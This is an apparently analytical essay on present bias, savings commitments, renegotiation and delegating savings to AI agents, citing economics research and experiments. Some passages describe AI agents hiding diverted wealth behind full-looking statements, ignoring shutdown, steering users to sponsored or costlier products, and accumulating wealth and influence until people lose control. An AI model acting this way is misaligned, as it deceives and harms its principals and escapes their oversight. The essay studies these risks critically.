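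Basu and Conning (2016), in *Breakable commitments*, study the same problem with a bank in the agent's place. As they put it, if someone will pay to commit their future selves, those future selves will pay to undo the commitment. In their main example, a sophisticated consumer with a β of 0.5 has $300 to spend over three periods. The consumer first wants to spend $150 immediately and $75 in each later period, but in the middle period would rather spend $100 of the remaining $150 and leave $50 for the last. If the bank can change the contract at no cost, it provides no commitment, because the consumer knows that it will make the change and can do no better than to sign a contract for $150, $100 and $50 from the start.

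The bank in this example could gain at most about $8 by renegotiating, so a $9 penalty for doing so would secure the original plan. A later version, *Threats to Commitment* (Basu and Conning, 2021), describes contracts that give the later self part of the extra spending to avoid an even costlier renegotiation.

Borrowers often revise their loans. Basu and Conning note that over 70% of new subprime mortgages just before the 2007 crisis refinanced existing ones, and that most of these refinancings also paid out cash. Borrowers renew more than 80% of payday loans instead of paying them off. Either present bias or a lack of money to repay would explain this.

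### Contracts that both sides want to change

*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) analyzes a firm that tries to keep out a competitor by committing to high output in a contract with its workers. If the competitor enters anyway, the firm and its workers would both do better by cutting output, so they change the contract. The competitor foresees this, so the contract doesn't deter it. A saver's contract with an agent has the same weakness, because the only parties who could enforce it both gain by dropping it.

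*Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* notes that a firm and its counterparty can undo a contract by agreement, but a firm can't undo a physical investment that way. It finds that renegotiation can destroy a contract's value as a commitment when both sides have the same information, but generally not when one side has private information. In Dewatripont's example, a firm and its workers may fail to agree on a cut in output because one side can't trust what the other tells it.

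Private information could protect a saver too. If the provider doesn't know how badly the saver wants the money, it may ask $20 for early release, and the saver will wait. But an AI agent that reads its owner's messages and bank statements could probably guess the $16 quite closely, so the two would be less likely to disagree about the price.

Reputation can make a provider refuse a profitable release. It might turn down $16 from one customer because a company known for selling releases will struggle to sell commitments to anyone who understands what they are buying. *Reputation, Renegotiation, and the Choice between Bank Loans and Publicly Traded Debt* (Chemmanur and Fulghieri, 1994) models banks that lend repeatedly and want to be known for choosing correctly between renegotiating with a troubled firm and closing it down. A provider of savings agents might want a reputation for releasing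 money after a job loss but not for a holiday. But naive savers wouldn't pay extra for such a provider, because they don't expect to need one.

Someone outside the contract could also enforce it. Suppose the saver must give $20 to a charity if they withdraw early. That would leave them with $80, less than $84, so they wait. But the charity gets nothing if they wait, so it would gain by accepting $5 instead. *Contracting with Third Parties* (Baliga and Sjostrom, 2009) shows that fines paid to a third party can still work in some settings where the parties are able to renegotiate and collude, though its models concern business investment and teamwork rather than self-control. The simplest solution for a saver is an enforcer that doesn't bargain, such as a tax authority with a penalty above 16%.

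Basu and Conning suggest that a bank could instead limit what it gains from renegotiating. The managers of a nonprofit can't keep its profits, so they have less reason to sell customers early release from their commitments. Basu and Conning think this helps explain why nonprofits and firms with socially minded owners have dominated microfinance, which makes small loans to poor people. This approach works only if customers can't go elsewhere, because otherwise for-profit lenders will refinance the nonprofit's customers and undo the commitments.

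### Does delegation only move the temptation?

Governments have a similar problem with inflation. They promise to keep it low, then are tempted to let it rise because a surprise increase can temporarily boost employment. Many have therefore handed control to an independent central bank, and some economists have proposed contracts that would penalize the bank for high inflation.

McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that such contracts "merely relocate" the motive for breaking the promise. The government has to enforce the contract, and it has a reason not to when surprise inflation looks attractive. Similarly, a saver who delegates to an agent has a reason to dismiss it when tempted to spend.

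McCallum also argued that a central bank could choose not to pursue short-term gains even without a binding commitment. An AI agent with no present bias could likewise stick to a savings plan, but its owner could still replace it.

Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, replied that democracies have institutions that make the delegation hard to renegotiate. Their example of a credible commitment is the European Central Bank, because European Union treaties guarantee its independence and every member state has to agree to amend them. Delegating a decision can therefore help if the delegation is harder to reverse than the decision itself was. By this standard, someone who can cancel an AI agent with one sentence gains little from delegating to it.

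In *How delegation improves commitment*, Perino (2010) found that McCallum is right if the best policy is known in advance. In that case, a delegate who is as hard to lock in as a policy adds nothing. Delegation helps when new information matters, because a delegate, unlike a fixed policy, can respond to it. This flexibility makes a strong commitment more attractive, so Perino concludes that governments will invest more in making it credible. A saver might similarly accept a much stronger lock on their account if an agent could open it in an emergency. The agent would then have to judge the saver's excuses, as with Schrage's escrow.

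Governments sometimes turn against the central banks they made independent. Bodea and Garriga (2022) argue in *Central bank independence in Latin America* that governments do this more forcefully when their preferences have moved further from the bank's, and that procedural hurdles also matter. An agent far more patient than its owner is probably at greater risk of dismissal for the same reason.

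### Long contracts with naive customers

Firms that try to profit from people's present bias can end up helping them. In *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) prove that the welfare loss from present bias shrinks to zero as contracts become longer. They measure welfare by the customer's long-run preferences, which leave out the present-bias factor β. The theorem applies to people who underestimate their own bias, and it assumes that firms know how biased each customer is and that each customer deals with only one firm.

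In a three-period example, a fully naive customer has $900 to spend, a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1. Their satisfaction in each period equals the square root of what they spend, and interest rates are zero. If the customer had to fix a plan at the start, they would spend $600 immediately and $150 in each later period.

A competing firm can offer $400 now and a choice in the second period. The patient option pays nothing in that period and $2,500 in the third. The impatient option pays $400 and then $100. At the start, the customer expects to choose the patient option, so the contract looks attractive. But in the second period, the customer values the impatient option at √400 + 0.5√100 = 25 and the patient option at 0.5√2500 = 25, so adding a tiny amount to the impatient option is enough to make the customer take it. The firm then pays $900 in total instead of $2,900.

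| Plan | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan the customer would choose at the start | $600 | $150 | $150 |
| What the customer gets from the firm's contract | $400 | $400 | $100 |
| Best plan by the customer's long-run preferences | $300 | $300 | $300 |

In a longer contract, the firm offers a choice like this in every period except the first and last. The customer keeps taking the impatient option and planning to make the sacrifice next time. By repeatedly putting off the sacrifice, they spend evenly until the final period. Over n periods, they spend like someone who maximizes

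u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + … + βδⁿ⁻¹uₙ

where β applies only to the last period. With $900 spread over 30 periods, this customer would spend $30.77 in each of the first 29 and $7.69 in the last. The best plan would be $30 in each.

The theorem also holds when customers can leave, if their welfare is compared with that of an unbiased person who can also leave. Contracts keep customers by charging them more at first and paying them back later, so customers who leave early lose what they overpaid. Life insurance can work this way. A commitment can therefore hold even when the principal can dismiss the agent, if dismissal is expensive enough.

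People who know their own present bias don't benefit in the same way. In a supplement to their paper, Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) show that a sophisticated person who signs the contract when they can already start spending will favor that first period, and a longer contract doesn't eliminate the resulting loss. Such a person would get the best plan only by signing before any spending began. In the usual version of the model, learning about one's present bias makes one worse off, so an agent that tried to teach its owner about this bias could leave the owner worse off.

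The theorem fails if firms don't know how biased their customers are. An unbiased person could sign the contract in the example, wait for the $2,500 and leave the firm with a $2,000 loss. To prevent this, firms offer more biased customers contracts with too little saving, which patient customers don't want.

AI agents may not make this failure less likely. An agent could learn about its owner's bias from years of spending records, but those records can't always separate present bias from ordinary impatience, and the provider may not share what it knows with the firm offering the contract. If a capable agent held its owner to the patient option, the firm would also lose money, just as it would with an unbiased customer, and firms would stop offering such contracts to people with good agents. The theorem describes naive people who choose for themselves, so it is a poor guide to a market in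 which patient agents choose for them.

The result also fails if people can sign contracts with several firms at once. A customer who expects $2,500 in the last period could borrow against it from another firm and spend the money in the second period. Each commitment then becomes easy to undo, and the loss from present bias remains however long the contract runs. Gottlieb and Zhang note that the original result holds again if contracting with a second firm costs enough.

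AI agents will probably make this failure more common. They can compare lenders, complete applications and move money in minutes, which makes it easier to deal with a second firm. The large American banks that refuse to let outside agents move money make this harder, but customers can still move it themselves.

The case for commitment also depends on treating the impatient self as mistaken. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models people whose patience varies at random from one period to the next, but who stand by their earlier plans. They may overestimate how patient they will be. The contracts can look much like those in Gottlieb and Zhang's model, but they often make people spend too late rather than too early. If people predict their patience correctly, a regulator can't improve on what the market offers.

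### What courts will enforce

A saver could try to solve the problem with a contract that forbids changes. Courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses, as Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026) explain in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*. In a 1919 New York case, *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." The parties can cancel the clause against changes like any other clause.

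In American and English law, a saver can normally revoke an agent's authority at any time without the agent's consent, even after promising not to. Breaking the promise may make the saver liable for damages, but courts rarely force anyone to keep an unwanted agent. The damages would usually compensate the agent for lost fees rather than the saver's future self for lost savings. A contract could set a higher exit fee, but courts may refuse to enforce a penalty out of proportion to the provider's interests.

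The exceptions are narrow and mostly cover authority that protects someone other than the principal, such as a lender's power to sell a borrower's collateral after a default. A savings agent acts for the saver's benefit, so its authority wouldn't normally qualify. An AI system also isn't a legal person, so any contract would be with its provider.

An irrevocable trust can bind more firmly because the saver gives up ownership of the money. A trustee holds it for the beneficiaries and must follow the terms of the trust. If the trustee accepted $16 to release the money early, it would breach its duty and might have to repay the loss itself. The trustee could be a company that uses an AI agent to manage the investments. The saver could not dismiss the agent unless the terms allowed it.

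A trust that benefits only the saver is a much weaker commitment. Since *Saunders v Vautier* in 1841, English courts have let an adult who is entitled to everything in a trust end it early. American courts generally let people end a trust that they set up solely for themselves. Adding children or other beneficiaries makes the trust harder to end, because they have to agree and those who are young or not yet born can't easily do so, but it also gives them a claim to the money. In many American states, a saver who set up the trust may still be able to borrow against it, because creditors can reach whatever the trustee could pay the saver.

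### Commitments in software

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared digital record, that makes payments automatically when certain conditions hold. A saver could put money into one that pays out on a set date and has no function for early withdrawal, so no provider could accept $16 to open it early. A smart contract can directly control only digital assets recorded on the blockchain, so locking an ordinary pension would still require a company or court to cooperate.

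Attar and colleagues use smart contracts in a more elaborate way. In their main model, an employer ties a worker's pay to results to encourage effort. Once the worker has made the effort, both would prefer a fixed wage, because tying pay to results now only exposes the worker to risk. But a worker who expects to be switched to a fixed wage has less reason to make the effort.

Attar and colleagues' solution lets the worker secretly tell the program that the employer has offered to renegotiate. The program then flips a virtual coin to decide whether to make the worker's existing terms better or worse. The worker alone sees the result and accepts the employer's offer only if the terms got worse. This makes offers so expensive that the employer never makes one. The program keeps its messages to and from the worker private during the bargaining and reveals them when the contract pays out. Attar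 and colleagues have written a working example with existing tools.

This mechanism lets the worker profit from rejecting the employer's offer. A saver who wants early release has no reason to sabotage their own request, so a simple time lock would probably suit them better.

Even a perfect lock doesn't stop the saver from borrowing against the locked money. A lender that pays 5% for its own funds could lend up to about $114 today against $120 due in a year, and the saver would accept anything above $84. They could share a gain of about $30, compared with $16 from early release. The lender needs confidence that it will be repaid, so a lock works better if the saver can't sell or pledge the locked money.

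Future income is even harder to lock up. If the saver with the $500 monthly plan dismissed the agent in June, a lock could protect the $2,500 deposited from January to May. But the saver could still spend the rest of their salary or hire an agent that asked fewer questions.

Locking the account instead of the agent avoids part of the original dilemma. The saver could correct, replace or shut down the agent at any time, but a new agent would face the same lock. It would be worse for the saver if the agent held the only key. If shutting the agent down destroyed the key, the saver would lose the money, and if the agent ignored a shutdown request, it would be the kind of uncorrectable agent that Wei Dai worried about.

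A notice period would let the saver keep the power to withdraw. Suppose the agent must obey every request, but only after a month. Neither payment is then immediate, so a saver who considers withdrawing values the $100 at $70 and the $120 at $84, and chooses to wait. This works only if β stops affecting the choice once the money is a month away. It also requires that nobody can waive the notice period, because the saver would still pay up to $16 to have the money today.

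## When does binding oneself do harm?

The saver in the previous section wanted their $100 early only because of present bias, so making them wait for $120 helped them. But people also have good reasons to want money early, such as a broken furnace or a sick child. A lock that stops the saver from booking a holiday also stops them from paying a doctor. Even if they could unlock the money with a month's notice, it would come too late.

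### Emergencies and temptations

Suppose an emergency happens with probability p, and a dollar spent in an emergency is worth twice as much as usual. If the money isn't locked up, this saver always takes the $100, because present bias makes the $120 seem worth only $84. Judged by their earlier plan, the $100 is worth 100 in ordinary times and 200 in an emergency, or 100 + 100p on average. Locking the money up gives them 120 either way, so locking it up is better only if p is below 20%.

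An agent that released the money only in real emergencies would give the saver 200 in an emergency and 120 otherwise, an average of 120 + 80p.

A penalty for early withdrawal can do part of the same job without anyone judging the saver's reasons. A $17 penalty is just large enough to make this saver wait in ordinary times. In an emergency, the remaining $83 is worth 166 to them, so they pay the penalty and take the money. If p is the chance of an emergency, the average value to the saver is 120 + 46p.

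| Arrangement | Value if p = 5% | Value if p = 10% | Value if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money free | 105 | 110 | 130 |
| Money locked | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| $17 penalty | 122.3 | 124.6 | 133.8 |
| Agent that recognizes emergencies | 124 | 128 | 144 |

The agent does best because it can tell an emergency from a temptation. The penalty takes money from the saver when they most need it. It also has to be between $16 and $58, because a smaller penalty wouldn't stop the saver from taking the holiday and a larger one would stop them from paying the doctor.

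### The best rule when nobody can check

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out how people should bind themselves when only they will know how badly they need the money. In their model, a need θ multiplies the value of spending now. The earlier self wants to maximize

θU(c) + W(k)

where c is spending now, k is what remains for later, and U and W measure the satisfaction from each. The later self makes the choice and maximizes θU(c) + βW(k). If an outsider could verify θ, a contract could depend on it and give the earlier self exactly what they wanted. Otherwise, the earlier self can only decide in advance which combinations of spending and saving to allow.

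A present-biased person with a small need behaves like an unbiased person with a larger one. With a β of 0.7, someone whose need is 1 makes the same choices as an unbiased person whose need is about 1.43, so their request looks reasonable. But if no need exceeds 2, a present-biased person whose need is above 1.4 wants to spend more than their earlier self would approve for any level of need, so there is no point in letting such people choose how much to overspend.

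Amador and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, which starts to bind at needs slightly below that 1.4. People could set this minimum themselves by locking part of their money in an account and leaving the rest free. The stronger their present bias, the higher the minimum should be.

A minimum is all they need if large needs don't become rare too abruptly. Writing f(θ) for how common each level of need is, the condition is

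θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β)

for every need too small for the minimum to bind. With a β of 0.7, the right-hand side is about −4.3, so a need that is 1% larger can be at most about 4.3% less common. Many standard distributions satisfy this. It can fail when needs cluster at a few sizes, as in the $100 example, where an emergency doubles the value of money and nothing in between ever happens. More complicated rules then do better, such as ruling out some middle amounts of spending.

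Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* corrected two of these results. It showed that the best contract can include penalties that simply waste money, even with only two levels of need, and that these penalties can fall on the people whose need is greatest. The $17 penalty is an example, since it does better than the lock even though the saver gets nothing for the $17.

The case for a minimum also depends on needs having an upper limit, because otherwise a request of any size could be genuine. Amador and colleagues give an example in which needs become rarer by the same factor each time they double in size. With a β of 0.7, the earlier self should impose no restrictions if that factor is below about ten, and should allow no choice if it is higher. The right amount of commitment can therefore depend on how often disasters happen, which few people know about their own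 lives.

### Locked accounts in the Philippines

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006) tested locked accounts with a small bank on the island of Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that blocked withdrawals until the customer reached a date or savings goal they had set. Although the account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, 202 people (28%) opened one. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one than other women.

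After a year, savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more per person in the group chosen for the offer than in a control group. This was 81% of the offer group's starting savings, though the estimate is imprecise. The gain over a third group, which had received only a visit encouraging saving, was 288 pesos and could have been due to chance.

Half of the locked accounts never received another deposit after the opening 100 pesos. Of the 62 people who locked their money until they reached a savings goal, only six reached it within the year. The rest normally could not withdraw their money until they did. People who had locked their money until a chosen date seemed happier with the arrangement. When 110 of their accounts reached that date, all but one of the owners left the money in the account.

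### Penalties that were too small

*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports a later experiment in the same region with 913 people in low-income areas. Marketers helped them write a savings plan for a coming expense, such as school fees, and gave them a free ordinary account. They then offered a random half of the group an instalment account that made the plan binding. Customers promised to deposit a fixed amount every week or two and chose a penalty, payable to charity, for falling three deposits behind. A quarter of the group could open the kind of locked account that Ashraf and colleagues had tested, and the rest received no further offer.

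| | Instalment account | Locked account |
|---|---|---|
| People who accepted the offer | 27% | 42% |
| Average gain in bank savings from the offer | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Customers who stopped after the opening deposit | 31% | 79% |
| Customers who completed their plan or reached their goal amount | 45% | 5% |

The instalment account raised average savings nearly three times as much as the locked account did. But 55% of the people who opened one defaulted and paid a penalty of around a day's wage or more. Of the 63 people who defaulted, 31 lost everything they had deposited.

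Bad luck doesn't explain most of these defaults, because people reported emergencies at a rate of only about 3% a week, while 31% stopped right after opening the account. Four in five customers chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. John argues that many people knew they needed a commitment but underestimated how strong it had to be.

The survey answers support this explanation. Among people who showed present bias, those who reported little temptation were more likely to open an account and then default. Those who reported strong temptation tended not to open one, and those who did chose higher penalties. Family disagreements probably mattered too, since customers with less say over the household budget defaulted more often.

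The $100 saver shows how a weak penalty can be worse than none. Suppose they believe their β is 0.8 when it is really 0.7. They expect to value waiting at $96, so a $5 penalty looks large enough to stop them from taking the money. When the time comes, they value waiting at only $84, so they take the money and pay the $5 every time. If p is 10%, the money is worth 104.5 on average with the penalty and 110 without it.

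John found similar failures in earlier experiments. In one, smokers in the Philippines staked their own savings on passing a nicotine test six months later, and 66% of those who signed up failed and lost their money. The offer still raised the share of smokers who quit by three percentage points. But the Indian data-entry workers described in the first section met their targets 97% of the time. They had half a day's pay at stake and had set themselves cautious targets.

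People may learn from a bad experience. When John offered a second round of the instalment account, 71% of those who had defaulted declined, while about two-thirds of those who had finished signed up again. But people might not discover a mistake about a retirement plan until it is too late to choose again.

### Why few people pay for commitment

The Philippine banks charged nothing to set up these commitments. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) tries to explain why people so rarely buy them. He models a chore that someone can put off, such as joining an employer's pension plan. The chore takes an hour, which costs the person $20 on average but ranges from $0 to $40 from day to day, depending on what else they have to do. Each day of delay costs another $5, roughly the employer contribution that a household earning $61,000 would miss. The person has a β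 of 0.7 and knows it.

Committing to do the chore on the first day would cost $20 on average. Someone who doesn't commit waits for a more convenient day, and present bias makes them wait a little too long. With these numbers, the model still gives them an average total cost of only about $16, including the cost of delay, compared with $15 under perfect self-control. Present bias costs them about $1, while committing would cost them about $4 more than not committing, so they wouldn't accept the commitment even if it were free.

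Commitment is the better choice with some other numbers, for example when the chore is about equally burdensome every day, but a $5 setup charge eliminates most of those cases. Partly naive people see even less to gain, because they underestimate how much they will procrastinate. Laibson calls commitment "a hothouse flower" that survives only in special conditions. The result may not carry over to retirement saving, because the stakes are higher when someone undersaves for decades than when they delay a chore.

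In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018), Laibson describes how even naive people, who don't recognize their own present bias, might end up with commitments by choosing organizations whose members have done well in the past. Savers could choose an AI agent in the same way.

### What an intelligent agent could add

An AI agent could make commitment easier by setting it up in minutes. It could also use information that ordinary contracts can't. In Laibson's model, nobody else knows how busy the person is on a given day, so a contract can't specify the most convenient day. An agent that could read the person's calendar might find that day, but this would save them only about a dollar. It would help far more by filling in the person's pension forms itself.

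The customers in John's study chose their own penalties and received no reminders. An agent could use someone's spending records to estimate how large a penalty they need, adjust deposits when their income varies, and suggest a trial month before the commitment becomes binding. The most useful advice for many of the people who defaulted would have been not to sign up.

An agent could also make emergency withdrawals easier. Both Philippine banks allowed them without a penalty, but the bank in the earlier study required documents such as a hospital bill or a death certificate. Nobody made an emergency withdrawal in the first six months of either experiment, although 45% of the people in John's final survey reported at least one emergency over a similar period. Some of those emergencies wouldn't have qualified, and many accounts held very little, but an agent that received a hospital bill could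 release the money without waiting for the owner to ask.

Asking for proof can do harm. *The Limits of Verifiability* finds that requiring evidence improves communication when two parties' interests are far enough apart, but worsens it when their interests are close and the evidence is incomplete. A saver who needs money to leave a violent partner wants the same outcome as a well-designed agent but may have no document to prove the need, while a saver who wants a holiday has a reason to invent an emergency. The agent has to respond before it knows which saver it is dealing with.

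The agent doesn't need to be certain that an emergency is real before releasing the money. In the $100 example, an unnecessary release leaves the saver 20 worse off, while refusing a real emergency leaves them 80 worse off, so the agent should release the money whenever it thinks the chance of a real emergency is above 20%.

A tempted saver could exploit such a lenient rule by using another AI system to write a convincing story or forge a hospital bill. Suppose the agent releases the money in every real emergency, but the saver also fools it in a fraction f of ordinary cases. If p is 10%, the agent is worth 128 − 18f. The saver would do better with the $17 penalty than with the agent if f is above about 19%, and better with a simple lock than with the agent if f is above about 44%.

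Even an agent that is hard to fool needs intimate information such as medical records, private messages and family finances to judge a request. Some savers would rather not reveal an illness or a pregnancy to get their own money. If p is 10%, a perfectly accurate agent is worth only 3.4 more than the $17 penalty, so anyone who values their privacy at more than that is better off with the penalty. The agent is worth more to people who would set the penalty too low, as many of John's customers seem to have done.

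## Who captures the returns to patience?

When an agent gets its principal to save more, up to three parties can claim the extra wealth. The principal holds the residual claim, the right to whatever is left after costs and fees. The provider can take fees, commissions on products the agent recommends, or other payments for steering the principal's choices. The agent may also have its own goals, which it can serve by directing resources the principal cannot take back.

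Suppose an account in the principal's name holds $950,000, but the agent has put $200,000 of it into fifty-year computing contracts that nobody else will buy. The statement still shows $950,000, though the principal could spend only $750,000. The agent might also vote the principal's shares and decide which start-ups to fund. The principal would legally own the wealth but have little say over how it is used.

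People might not be able to reverse this once it had happened on a large scale. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, Paul Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to undo the arrangement. This could happen without anyone losing legal ownership of anything.

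### When the fee costs more than the extra saving earns

Someone who saves $8,000 a year for 40 years at 5% ends up with about $966,000. Suppose an agent gets them to save $10,000 a year but charges 1% of the balance annually, so their money grows at 4%. They end up with about $950,000, which is $16,000 less, even though they saved $80,000 more over the 40 years.

| Saved each year | Annual fee | Balance after 40 years |
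|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | None | $966,000 |
| $10,000 | None | $1,208,000 |
| $10,000 | 0.3% of the balance | $1,123,000 |
| $10,000 | 1% of the balance | $950,000 |
| $10,000 | 1%, but only on the extra $2,000 a year and its growth | $1,156,000 |

The extra saving would add $242,000 without a fee, but the 1% fee costs $258,000 because it also applies to the $8,000 a year that the person would have saved anyway.

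An agent that charges 1% must raise this person's saving by about 27% for them to break even. Automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income on average, which would be an increase of less than a tenth for someone already saving 8% of their pay. The fee makes more sense for someone who would otherwise save nothing. It could also be worth paying if the agent raised returns. Users of the Italian savings app who made every deposit by hand lost 1.5 percentage points a year through bad timing, so an agent that prevented this would more than cover a 1% fee.

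How a provider charges also affects how patient it wants its customers to be. A provider that takes a percentage of assets loses income whenever a customer withdraws money, so it may prefer that a retired customer keep saving even when they would be better off spending. A provider that earns money on each trade prefers customers who trade often.

### Steering customers towards worse products

By May 2026, some users of ChatGPT's Free and Go plans could see labelled ads below its answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). These ads are separate from the advice, but a provider could also have its agent change the advice itself, which would be harder for customers to notice.

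*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested how well this works with a savings plan. Participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much to invest in an index fund. They then chose between two companies whose funds tracked the same index. The first charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final balance, and the second charged 6 units and 3%. However the index moved, the second was better for anyone investing at least 67 units a period, and the first for everyone else. Someone who invested all 100 units lost about 2% of their final balance by choosing the first company.

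Without advice, 64% of people chose the better company. Others first talked to an adviser that promoted one of the two companies, selected at random.

| Adviser | Chose the better company when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better company when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| AI chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant, working for a commission | 80% | 49% |

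The chatbot was capable of giving good advice. When Greubel and colleagues simply asked the same model to find the better company, it did so in 99% of test cases. People using the bank's chatbot knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which choice would earn it. They followed the advice just as often. The wrong choice usually cost only a few pence, so people might check more carefully when choosing a pension.

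Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found that people chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when an AI tried to persuade them, compared with 22.4% when they used an ordinary search engine. Most didn't notice the persuasion. It is less clear that the persuasion harmed them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that a test of whether people would rather keep their book or have $1 found no significant difference between the groups. People can still enjoy a book that an AI steered them towards. Steering them to a more expensive version of the same index fund would harm them more clearly, because they would pay more and get nothing extra.

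Customers can sometimes protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier research in which most of 23 models, when mildly encouraged by their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper tested short prompts that a user could add, such as a request for a table. The best prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. This helps someone comparing prices on a screen, but it wouldn't help someone whose agent buys investments without showing them the options.

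A provider can also profit by making its customers less patient. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* reports that models tested by researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton recommended sponsored payday loans and failed to disclose paid placements. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) notes that no rule requires companies to disclose their agents' conflicts of interest, and proposes a legal duty of loyalty.

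### What competition can and cannot fix

Competition lowers prices most when customers compare them. If a rival offered the agent in the fee example for 0.3% instead of 1%, a customer who chose the rival at the start would end up with $173,000 more. But an existing customer would have to switch, which takes effort now and saves money later.

Suppose switching takes an hour that the customer values at $20, and their account holds $100,000. The higher fee costs them about $1.90 a day. If they have a β of 0.7 and don't know it, switching today costs $20, while switching tomorrow seems to cost only 0.7 × $21.90, or about $15. So every day they put it off until the next. They will switch only when a day's delay costs more than about $8.60, which requires a balance of almost $450,000. At $10,000 a year, that takes about 26 years. An agent could do the paperwork in seconds, but its provider would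 lose a customer.

Firms can design contracts around such mistakes. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, who studied the gym members described in the first section, worked out which contracts are most profitable when customers underestimate their own present bias. If a product takes effort now and brings benefits later, as exercise does, customers expect to use it more than they will, so the firm charges less per use than it costs to provide. Customers underestimate how much they will use products they enjoy now and pay for later, such as credit cards, so the firm charges more than cost. In both cases, it delays some of its fees and makes leaving expensive. A provider of savings agents that followed this strategy might offer free deposits, renew subscriptions automatically, and charge high fees for early withdrawals.

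Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, show that contracts like these can survive even when competition drives profits to zero. In their model, someone borrows an amount c, repays q in the next period and repays r in the one after. If k measures how much a repayment hurts, the borrower initially wants to maximize

c − k(q) − k(r)

When the first repayment falls due, present bias makes borrowers weight k(r) by only β, so they want to postpone more of the debt.

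Suppose k(x) = x²/200, β is 0.7 and lenders can raise money at zero interest. A sophisticated borrower gets $200 and repays $100 twice, which is worth 100 to them by the formula above. A naive borrower gets a more tempting offer of $243 now for a single repayment of $156. The contract also lets them repay $100 at first and $143 later. They don't expect to use this option, but when the time comes it looks no worse than paying $156, and the lender can make it slightly better. Postponing $56 therefore costs them $143.

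| | Sophisticated borrower | Naive borrower's expectation | Naive borrower's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | $200 | $243 | $243 |
| First repayment | $100 | $156 | $100 |
| Second repayment | $100 | $0 | $143 |
| Value to the borrower | 100 | 121 | 91 |

The lender only breaks even. But a rival offering the sophisticated borrower's loan would not attract this customer, because that loan is worth 100 to them and they expect 121 from the tempting one. Through competition, the profits the lender would otherwise make go to customers as a larger loan, which they then repay in a way they didn't plan.

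In this example, a small misjudgment does as much damage as a large one, since the outcome is the same whether the borrower believes their β is 0.71 or 1. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that banning large penalties for postponing small amounts can help, because borrowers who are only slightly naive then predict their own behavior fairly well. American rules introduced in 2008 and 2009 limited some such penalties on mortgages and credit cards.

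An AI agent's years of records could help firms find the customers who make these mistakes. Heidhues and Kőszegi's *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (2017) shows that knowing a customer is naive makes a firm more willing to exploit them in wasteful ways, even in a competitive market. This knowledge does little harm in Gottlieb and Zhang's very long contracts but can make shorter ones worse.

### Do economists expect large losses to AI agents?

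An agency rent is what an agent earns beyond the minimum it would accept for the work, because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. Suppose careful work costs an agent $10 and raises the chance of a good result from 50% to 75%. The principal sees only the result, and can pay a bonus for a good one but can't impose a fine for a bad one. The bonus must be at least $40 to make care worthwhile, since care raises the chance of earning it by 25 percentage points. With a $40 bonus, a careful agent expects to earn $30 for work that costs it $10, so its rent is $20.

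The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that such losses are usually limited. Standard models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them still tend to be modest. A more capable agent may take more, but it also produces more for its principal. Hanson doubts, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers would be worse off with smarter ones. He also lists impatience among the things that make agency more difficult. Patient agents should therefore be easier to employ, perhaps because they have more to lose from a bad reputation.

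Hanson was responding to Christiano, who had described people gradually losing control of society to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals or seek influence. For a 2020 review, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Christiano was asked whether this scenario required unusually large rents, and he said it didn't. In his view, ordinary rents would make AI systems richer, and people could become richer too. But people's share of influence over the future would shrink, and the AI systems might eventually use their wealth in a conflict with people.

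A small rent can have this effect if the agent reinvests it. Suppose a principal starts with $100, earns 5% a year and spends nothing. The agent takes 1% of the principal's balance each year and invests it at the same 5%.

| Year | Principal's wealth | Agent's wealth | Principal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $480 | $224 | 68% |
| 72 | $1,684 | $1,670 | 50% |
| 100 | $5,050 | $8,100 | 38% |
| 200 | $255,000 | $1,474,000 | 15% |

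After a century, the principal is fifty times richer, as Hanson might expect, but the agent has most of the wealth, as Christiano feared. This result requires someone to keep the rent and reinvest it for generations. A patient agent with its own goals would be well suited to do that, but a provider that spent its fees on staff and computers would not.

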